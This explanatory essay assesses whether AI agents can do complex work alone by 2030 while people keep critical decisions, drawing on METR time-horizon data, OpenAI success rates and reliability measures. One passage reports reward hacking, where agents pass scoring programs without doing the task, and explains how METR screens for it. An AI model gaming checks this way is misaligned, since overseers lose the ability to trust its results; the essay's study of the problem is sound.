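# Can AI systems handle complex tasks on their own by 2030, with people deciding what is critical?

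## What the claim says and how to test it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 often describe a division of labour in which AI systems carry out complex work on their own, in places such as hospitals, warehouses and schools, while people keep the most important decisions. The idea predates the chatbots that made AI widely known, and United Nations bodies now repeat parts of it. It is attractive because the machine does most of the work and a person remains responsible. But the two claims, that AI can do the work and that people can supervise it, need separate evidence. A system may be very good at the work while its supervisor is poor at spotting its mistakes.

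### Who has made the claim

In the summer of 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 979 technology developers, business leaders, researchers and activists whether most people would be better off by 2030. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports that 63% were hopeful that they would be, while 37% thought they would not. The question was about human welfare, so the 63% is not a forecast that machines will work unaided. The report also calls the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing", so the percentages apply only to those who replied.

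The written replies in the Pew Research Center's chapter on 2030 come closer to the claim. Sumandra Majee, an architect at the networking company F5 Networks, wanted machines to take over routine checks and said human doctors "should only do the critical parts". Kenneth Cukier, an editor at *The Economist*, expected algorithms to diagnose many diseases with doctors still "in the loop". Stowe Boyd, who ran the firm Work Futures, pictured highly automated warehouses with a human in some sense "in charge". Kristin Jenkins of the BioQUEST Curriculum Consortium described software that tracks students' progress and sets practice, leaving instructors free for more complex learning.

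These respondents had different reasons for keeping a human involved, and those reasons affect how long the arrangement would last. Majee saw no need for an expert in basic testing. Boyd expected governments to restrict automation in order to slow unemployment. Kenneth Grady, a futurist who taught law at Michigan State University, thought AI would not match people at fitting treatment to values, as when a family accepts a less effective treatment for a better quality of life. Better AI weakens the case for keeping a person only to catch errors, but it does not remove a legal requirement or obviously settle whose values should decide.

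Some respondents doubted the 2030 date. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, expected AI to be used in some areas but not to run reliably across whole systems. An anonymous respondent thought that organisations, professions and regulators usually need far more than 12 years to adapt to changing technology. Neither objection depends much on what an AI system can do in a laboratory.

A newer and bolder version of the claim comes from the *AI for Good Impact Report* (2026), by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the consultancy Deloitte. Its executive summary describes "agentic" systems that "can act autonomously, making decisions and learning without human intervention". The summary also lists human-in-the-loop oversight among the safeguards, but does not specify which decisions should go to the human. On its web page about the report, ITU says the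 shift to agentic systems is already evident in healthcare, logistics, finance and public administration, but does not list education. The summary's examples from education are mostly tutoring, personalised lessons and the analysis of assessments, which are some way from running a school's work unaided.

ITU and Deloitte also cite a forecast from the research firm Gartner that agentic AI could make 15% of routine work decisions autonomously by 2028. Even if the forecast is right, AI would still be far from making most decisions two years before 2030.

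The most recent statement is also the most confident about what AI can do now. In July 2026, UN News (2026) summarised the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up to assess the technology. According to the summary, agents can increasingly plan tasks, use digital tools and complete complex assignments "with little or no human oversight". This describes what agents can do, but not how often they succeed or what happens when they fail.

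### How an agent works through a task

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. An agent uses tools and pursues a goal through a series of actions without needing a prompt at each step, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers and then waits for the next prompt.

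Suppose a medical supplier asks an AI agent to get a late pallet of dialysis fluid to a clinic by Thursday. The core of the agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model first writes a plan to locate the pallet, find the cause of the delay, compare the alternatives and book one. Then it writes a request, in a fixed format, for the carrier's tracking record. The model cannot look anything up by itself, so the software around it recognises the request, runs the search and returns the result as text. A program that the agent can call in this way is known as a tool.

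The answer is that the truck has broken down. The plan no longer works, so the model revises it and requests quotes from other carriers. The model continues this way, using the result of each action to choose the next, until it produces an output that ends the task or something stops the run, such as a spending limit above which the software requires a person's signature.

This task is complex in a fairly strict sense because it has several steps that depend on one another, and the right next step depends on information that nobody had at the start. Complexity is different from difficulty, since reading a single scan may be very hard and still be one step. The dependence between steps also makes such work risky to leave unsupervised. Feng and colleagues point out that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. If the agent looks up the wrong pallet at the beginning,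 everything it does afterwards may be useless, even if it does each step competently.

Tests of AI systems often leave out some of the complexity of real work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) with tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders rated the output of leading systems as equal to or better than human work 47.6% of the time, which was impressive for 2025. But the benchmark's designers had specified the tasks precisely, and in much professional work someone must first work out what the task is.

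### Critical decisions and the person's place

A decision is critical if a mistake could have serious or hard-to-reverse effects on someone's health, safety, money, rights or education. Changing a drug dose is critical, and so is giving a grade that bars a student from a course. Choosing between two carriers for a clinic's dialysis fluid is usually clerical work, but it becomes critical if the clinic has one day's supply left. Whether a decision is critical therefore depends on its circumstances, and no fixed list of job titles or types of action can settle it. This will be a problem for AI agents that must refer critical decisions to a person, because they have to recognise those decisions first.

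A person can oversee the system in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the agent proposes a carrier and waits. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, so the agent books the carrier and the dispatcher can cancel. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, grades autonomy in roughly the same way. At the low end, the application can initiate nothing further until its users confirm. Higher up, users can correct or override decisions the application has already made, and the top grade is called "human-out-of-the-loop".

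The difference matters most when an action is hard to undo, like giving an injection, rather than easy to reverse, like making a booking. When an action is hard to undo, a person on the loop offers little protection unless the system leaves enough time to intervene. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight for some uses.

### A scale of autonomy

Researchers have long used finer distinctions than "in the loop" and "on the loop". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and to the levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the user's role.

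Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale by asking the same agent, at every level, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
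| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and takes over any step |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone, but stops for a missing password or a sign-off | Approves, rejects or supplies what is missing |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report with code and figures | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

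The term "consultant" can be confusing because it refers to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale but to the AI system in an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents the two scales side by side.

The claim about 2030 describes level 4, where the agent does the work and the user approves consequential actions. Yet Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions, where a wrong decision does not carry significant risk. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs much expertise, which is common in healthcare. The claim can still hold, but only if someone can separate the routine part of a clinician's work from the critical part and keep them apart while the work is going on. Feng and colleagues include among their open questions how an agent can reliably know when to seek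 approval and how to prevent users from approving everything without much thought.

Their other main point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a weak one run unattended. A product on sale at level 4 or 5 is therefore poor evidence for the claim, because it shows only that a company chose to remove the human from most steps, and that choice may have been a bad one. The "user" on this scale may be another AI agent, so anyone who wants people to make the critical decisions has to add that requirement.

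### Three conditions

For the claim to be true, three things have to hold.

1. The system finishes long, complex tasks without help. Researchers measure this by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a given probability.
2. It does so dependably. One success in a demonstration is compatible with many failures when the same task comes round again.
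3. The human check removes the errors that matter. The critical cases have to reach a person, and the person has to put them right.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. An agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. It refers 30 of those 50 to a reviewer and acts on the other 20 without any signal that something is amiss. The reviewer corrects 24 of the 30, a catch rate of 80%. That leaves 26 wrong decisions, a residual error of 2.6%. In symbols, with *e* for the system's error rate, *r* for the share of errors it refers and *c* for the catch rate:

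residual error = *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

Even a flawless reviewer would miss the 20 errors that never reached them. The total number of errors is also not enough to judge the result, because a single wrong dose may kill, while 26 clumsy sentences in letters to parents are a nuisance.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much human help an agent needs. The tester runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen threshold, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, then also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is the least human involvement it needs to pass. This would test the claim better than a score for unaided work, but it has two limits. Somebody must choose the threshold, and one that is acceptable for feedback on essays would be reckless for prescriptions. The standby user also knows it is a test,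 and may watch more closely than a tired reviewer at the end of a shift.

### Three readings and a date

People who agree with the claim may mean different things by it. The weak reading is that AI systems will handle some bounded tasks alone in each field, such as rebooking a delayed shipment or drafting a discharge letter. A few well-run deployments would be enough to make this true. The middle reading is that they will do most of the routine multi-step work. The strong reading is that they will do whole jobs, such as a dispatcher's, and only rarely refer a case to a person. Referral matters most under the strong reading, because people would see so few cases that good results would depend almost entirely on the system referring the right ones.

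The OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes several scenarios for 2030 without choosing between them. In "progress slows", systems complete well-scoped tasks that would take a person hours or days, and people review the important decisions. This is enough for the weak reading. In "progress continues", systems perform many professional tasks that might take a month, with high autonomy inside limits that people set. This comes close to the middle reading, but only for work in digital environments. Systems still have difficulty in complex real-world settings, which would include hospital wards and loading docks. Only "progress accelerates" comes near the strong reading. In that scenario, systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, but robots still largely lag behind human workers unless developers build them for a specific role.

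Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and conclude that the evidence up to October 2025 rules none of them out, including one in which progress stalls altogether. The paper does not represent the OECD's official view, and it would be wrong to cite it as a forecast that any of the three readings will come true.

"By 2030" is also ambiguous, since it can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. Those deadlines are about 39 and 51 months from October 2026. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months. If that pace held, systems could complete tasks more than three times as long at the end of 2030 as at the start.

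## How long a task AI systems can finish alone

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence on the first of the three conditions, that AI systems can finish long, complex tasks without help. The chart shows growth from tasks of a few minutes in 2023 to tasks of many hours in 2026. But nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, and they are tidier than most paid work. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing figures on how often agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, and these make the agents look much less capable.

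### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires people to do each task and times them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

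METR could not time every task in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed its public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

METR connects a model to software that gives it tools, runs the resulting agent six times on each task, and uses a program to score each run as a pass or a fail. The shortest tasks involve looking up a fact. A typical long task might be repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault. A set of a thousand separate one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

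Finally, METR fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In an analysis of its own method from March 2026, METR gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p*(*t*) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and *h* and β are the two numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any other level of success:

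horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for the Anthropic model, from December 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model should finish a one-hour task about 72% of the time and an eight-hour task about 43% of the time. It should also fail a two-minute task about once in 20 attempts.

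That shallow curve is why the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% one. A headline such as "AI can now do five-hour tasks" describes tasks that the AI completes only about half the time. The 80% figure matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a job, and even that allows one failure in five. METR does not report a 99% horizon, for reasons related to reliability.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, so an agent may always pass some and always fail others.

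The human times also come from contractors whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, people who have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code might need far less time for the same job, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee gets done in a day.

### The series so far

The second version of METR's test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. The first five rows use values METR published with that version in January 2026, and the last row uses later values from METR's March analysis and its website.

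| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

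In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making their curves too shallow. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%, so the rows for the later models are not exactly comparable. This change is small compared with the roughly 200-fold rise in horizons over three years.

The speed of the rise depends on the start date and on which tasks are in the test. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older version of the test gave 109 days since 2024, although it covered many of the same models. METR thinks the tasks it added probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. I would not put much weight on the difference between a three-month and a four-month doubling time.

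In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 introduced a new set of longer tasks, TH2. The reported horizons on these tasks are about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Agents did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Leaving critical decisions to people, as the claim about 2030 does, would only partly make up for this, because an agent needs some judgement to notice that it has reached such a decision.

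Extrapolating from 12 hours on the old tasks to a working week on the new ones would be a mistake, because the estimates depend on which tasks are used. When METR moved from its first set of tasks to Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

### Why the earlier test ran out of long tasks

METR can locate an agent's 50% point only if the agent passes some tasks and fails others. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left few tasks that could show where its abilities ended. As a result, the estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

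METR had few long tasks from the start. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. None was longer than 30 hours.

With so few long tasks, ordinary choices in the analysis begin to matter. METR's March analysis worked through several of them for Claude Opus 4.6:

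- Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cuts its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can do.
- Pretending that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers the horizon to 9 hours. That sounds absurd, since the pretended results are better than the real ones. It happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint to the right.
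- Errors in the human times probably push the estimate up as well, because the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be there partly by mistake. Correcting for this might take about 30% off the horizons of the leading models, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models, by up to 35% when different curves are used. Many raise the 80% horizon, which doubles in some versions. So the 50% horizon, the figure usually reported, may be too high, while the 80% horizon, which matters more for unattended work, may be too low. METR also found that the results of reasonable choices mostly stayed within the published intervals, which were already very wide.

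Cheating also complicates the measurement, because an agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them. The estimated horizon is higher if flagged runs count as successes than if they count as failures, and this choice changed the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating also matters to anyone who plans to use agents unattended, because a busy supervisor would miss a system that passes a check without doing the work.

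Adding harder tasks is slow because someone has to invent a problem that takes a skilled person days, write a program that can mark it, and preferably pay several people to do it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff doubted whether colleagues could produce enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure agents through the end of 2026. The same author pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the measured horizons would suggest. The limits of the test could therefore make agents look weaker than they are, as well as stronger.

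### What a longer horizon means

To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. On that assumption, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big an improvement as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, since both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026. They used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty relates to human time, without fixing the shape of the relation in advance. The fitted line is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A typical 25-minute task in this set is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical 3-minute one. A model that has just become good enough for the shorter task will soon manage the longer one too, so its time horizon will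 jump even though the model has improved only a little.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curves were better, and not just more flexible, by hiding groups of related tasks from the statistical model and then predicting how the AI systems would do on them. Their estimates beat the baseline on all 12 measures. The baseline was a close variant of METR's method that did better than the original. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

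This leaves the exponential trend in METR's chart intact, although some of the jumps in minutes are misleading. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so its statistical method does not create the exponential growth, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original series.

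The flat stretch mostly affects the older part of the record, because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago. The bigger problem for the years up to 2030 is that nobody knows the shape of the line beyond the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that it will stay straight. Tasks of several weeks might be much harder for an AI system than tasks of several days, or they might be barely harder, in which case horizons would rise sharply.

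Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks are so unlike real ones. A program has to be able to grade them, which excludes most questions of value. They involve no other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

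Most of these facts are not in dispute, and METR itself lists many of the same limitations. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when scoring considered the work as a whole rather than only what a program could check. I think Witkin is right that a time horizon cannot be applied to a hospital or a school, but his stronger conclusion does not follow. Within this set of tasks, the time a person needs for a task predicts fairly well how difficult it is for AI systems, and those systems have plainly improved at these tasks. We need a measure of how much of that improvement carries over to real work.

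### Success on real work at OpenAI

The best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published on 18 November. It estimates how often coding agents succeed on their own at tasks OpenAI's researchers give them.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose a great deal in seven months but were still below one half in October, even at a company with early access to some of the strongest models and staff who know how to use them.

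Success rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run (the long process in which a model learns from data), 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An organisation could reasonably leave an agent to watch a training run and call someone if it goes wrong, but it would be unwise to let the same agent write inference code unsupervised.

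OpenAI says in the first report of the series, from September, that it judged whether an agent succeeded by using an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines records of the work. The length of each task is also an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. The November figures come from an updated method, so some of these details may not apply to them.

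Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a cleaner number but may bias it. It is easy to tell whether code runs or crashes, but it can take months to discover that a sensible-looking plan for an experiment was a waste of effort. If agents are worse at work that is hard to judge, the published rate is too high. The report does not provide enough detail to tell whether this is so.

The researchers' choice of tasks creates a larger uncertainty, because they do not delegate work at random. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. For example, if a researcher learns that agents are good at watching training runs and bad at inference code, she may give them more runs to watch and keep the inference code for herself. The agents'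 success rate would then rise even if they were no better than before.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People who come to trust their agents may give them harder and vaguer tasks, and according to the September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. The median researcher also used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would show how much of the change came from better agents and how much from better delegation, but these figures were not collected that way.

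In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That seems closer to level 3 on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, where the agent leads but keeps coming back to the user for guidance, than to an agent that works alone and stops only for approval.

OpenAI nevertheless announced in the same report that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because "able to" can mean succeeding some of the time and "well-defined" excludes less clearly specified tasks. The researchers clearly value the agents. Infobae reports that 27 out of 28 in an internal poll would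 rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. An assistant that fails half the time can still be very useful to someone who can spot the failures, but the result then depends partly on that person's skill.

### Sixteen minutes or several hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from these data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he writes that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. He gives a figure of about 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

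He compares these with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on that index. Extending this trend to the newest models gives horizons of between six and nine hours, while people at OpenAI and Google see horizons of minutes. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the one seen at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one seen at Google.

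Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes can be right even though agents succeed at nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours, because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two October rates with each range of hours treated as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 51 minutes and 13 minutes. Two points are a poor basis for a curve, and the close match with Naam's number is partly luck, because his includes adjustments that this calculation does not. Still, the calculation suggests how the 50% horizon could more than double in seven months while the 80% horizon barely moved. It also fits Naam's other claim, that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of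 METR's chart would predict.

Naam anticipates the main replies to his argument. The most important is that a task's length depends on who does it. METR times a capable programmer who is new to the project, whereas the people delegating tasks at OpenAI do such work every day. An expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would call three hours long could take the person who delegated it 18 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about 4-fold at Google. Naam accepts that this explains some of the difference but says the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold".

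Real instructions are also messier than METR's. A researcher may make an ambiguous or impossible request, and failing at it is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Sometimes the agent's tools break down. Naam has already raised his figure for OpenAI above what the company's own data would give, to allow for both problems. The size of the adjustment is his own judgement, though he says his main conclusions depend little on it.

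Correcting for unclear requests and broken tools is right when measuring a model's ability. But the 2030 claim concerns work in organisations, where both are normal. A hospital will not rewrite every instruction so that an agent can follow it. The uncorrected number may therefore be a better guide to that claim, although it describes the first years of using agents, and both instructions and tools can improve.

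The benchmark figures in the comparison are uncertain too. Naam obtained the horizons of six to nine hours at 80% success for these models by extending a rule of thumb, not from METR's measurements. He reads METR's own chart as showing a highest 80% horizon of about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. I find his lower numbers believable for what staff at OpenAI and Google currently experience, but the size of the gap is much less certain than a figure like "33 times" implies.

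### Work outside software

Even OpenAI's data come from software developers. A test of ordinary professional tasks, such as the GDPval benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, is more relevant to the fields in which forecasters expect AI to work alone by 2030. The top score when GDPval appeared in autumn 2025 was 47.6%, the figure the OECD working paper cites, which counts ties as successes. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model.

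Models have become much stronger since then, so even the later score is better read as a record of past performance than as a limit. Neither score is comparable with OpenAI's 46% for research tasks. GDPval measures whether an expert likes the AI's work at least as much as a person's, not whether either contains serious errors. An AI system could tie with a human on a care plan that both got wrong. GDPval's tasks are also precisely specified, so they leave out the ambiguity that seems to cause some of the trouble at OpenAI and Google.

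METR has measured time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the longest tasks AI systems can finish may be a thousand times longer in one kind of work than in another. In some areas the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that on tests of video understanding, how long a task takes a person had little to do with whether the AI succeeded. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time was a weak predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Managers outside software therefore cannot choose which tasks to give an agent simply by picking the short ones.

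## Whether AI systems succeed every time

A time horizon is an average over many different tasks, but a clinic that wants an agent to reorder its dialysis fluid every week needs to know whether an agent that did this job last week will do it again this week. Most published scores don't show this, because they come from one run of each task or an average over several. In 2026, several research groups ran the same tasks many times. The strongest agents repeated their successes far more often than they would if each run were independent, but they still failed at least once on many tasks that they completed in other runs.

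### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose a carrier tests two agents on a large set of jobs, such as rebooking delayed freight, and both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A completes the same 80% of jobs on every run and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing any job on each run, regardless of its earlier results. After one run of each job, the two agents look the same. After eight runs, A has succeeded all eight times on 80% of the jobs, while B has done so on only about 17% (0.8⁸).

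Agent A is much easier to manage. If the carrier discovers that A fails whenever a shipment crosses a customs border, it can give those shipments to its staff. B's failures can turn up anywhere, so somebody has to check everything it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also argues against relying on average success rates, because an organisation can divide work between people and agents only when failures are predictable. A's drawback is that trying again never helps. If it misreads one customs form, it will probably misread every form of that kind.

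To tell such agents apart, researchers measure success on all *k* runs, usually written pass^k. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. An agent with eight successes in ten runs has 28 pairs of successful runs out of 45 possible pairs, so its estimate for two runs is 62%. The final score is the average over all tasks. When *k* equals *n*, the score is simply the share of tasks that the agent never failed.

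An older measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Over eight runs, B scores almost 100% on this measure and A scores 80%. The measure suits an agent if someone can easily check several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers often can. It makes little sense for an agent that books lorries or changes prescriptions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long workflows in which each step depends on earlier ones, points out that an agent whose actions have side effects "does not get free retries".

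### How errors accumulate over many steps

The same multiplication applies within a single task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result, then its chance of getting two steps right is *q* × *q*, and its chance of getting *n* steps right is

success = *q*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 98% of the time. For a 100-step task, the figures are 37% and 90%. To complete a 20-step task 99 times in 100, the agent would have to get about 99.95% of the steps right.

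An accounting test shows something similar in real results. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on filling in 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. Each workpaper had about ten scored checks and passed only if all of them were right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 95.8% of the checks right, but only 69.2% of its workpapers passed. If each workpaper had ten independent checks, each with a 95.8% chance of being right, 65% would pass. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 27%, and 27.5% passed. Checks on one spreadsheet are not successive steps, and their number varies, so the close match is partly luck. But it does show how a model can get over 95% of checks right and still make a mistake in nearly a third of its workpapers.

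It is often wrong to assume that steps succeed or fail independently, because agents can notice and repair errors. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repaired half of its errors, its success rate would rise to 99.5% per step, and from 82% to 90% over 20 steps. Huang and colleagues also gave ten models completed workpapers and told them to correct any errors. The average pass rate rose for every model. For Claude Opus 5.5 it rose from 29% to 62%, but more than a third of the workpapers still failed, and some were worse after the corrections.

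Errors can also cluster. An agent might confuse days and months in one run out of 100 and get all 20 steps of that run wrong. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but the agent completes 99% of its runs instead of the 82% the formula predicts, so the formula is too pessimistic in this case. It is too optimistic when an early mistake makes later ones more likely, because a step that is right 99% of the time in isolation may be right much less often after an earlier mistake.

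### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that applies this reasoning to time horizons. It assumes that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of success then halves every time the task grows by the length of the 50% horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀). Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

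*T*(*p*) = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. From the 50% horizon, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. This comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because both horizons depend on METR's choice of curve. The largest changes METR found would cut the 50% horizon by 35% and double the 80% horizon. The formula would then predict 60 minutes, and METR's estimate would be 54.

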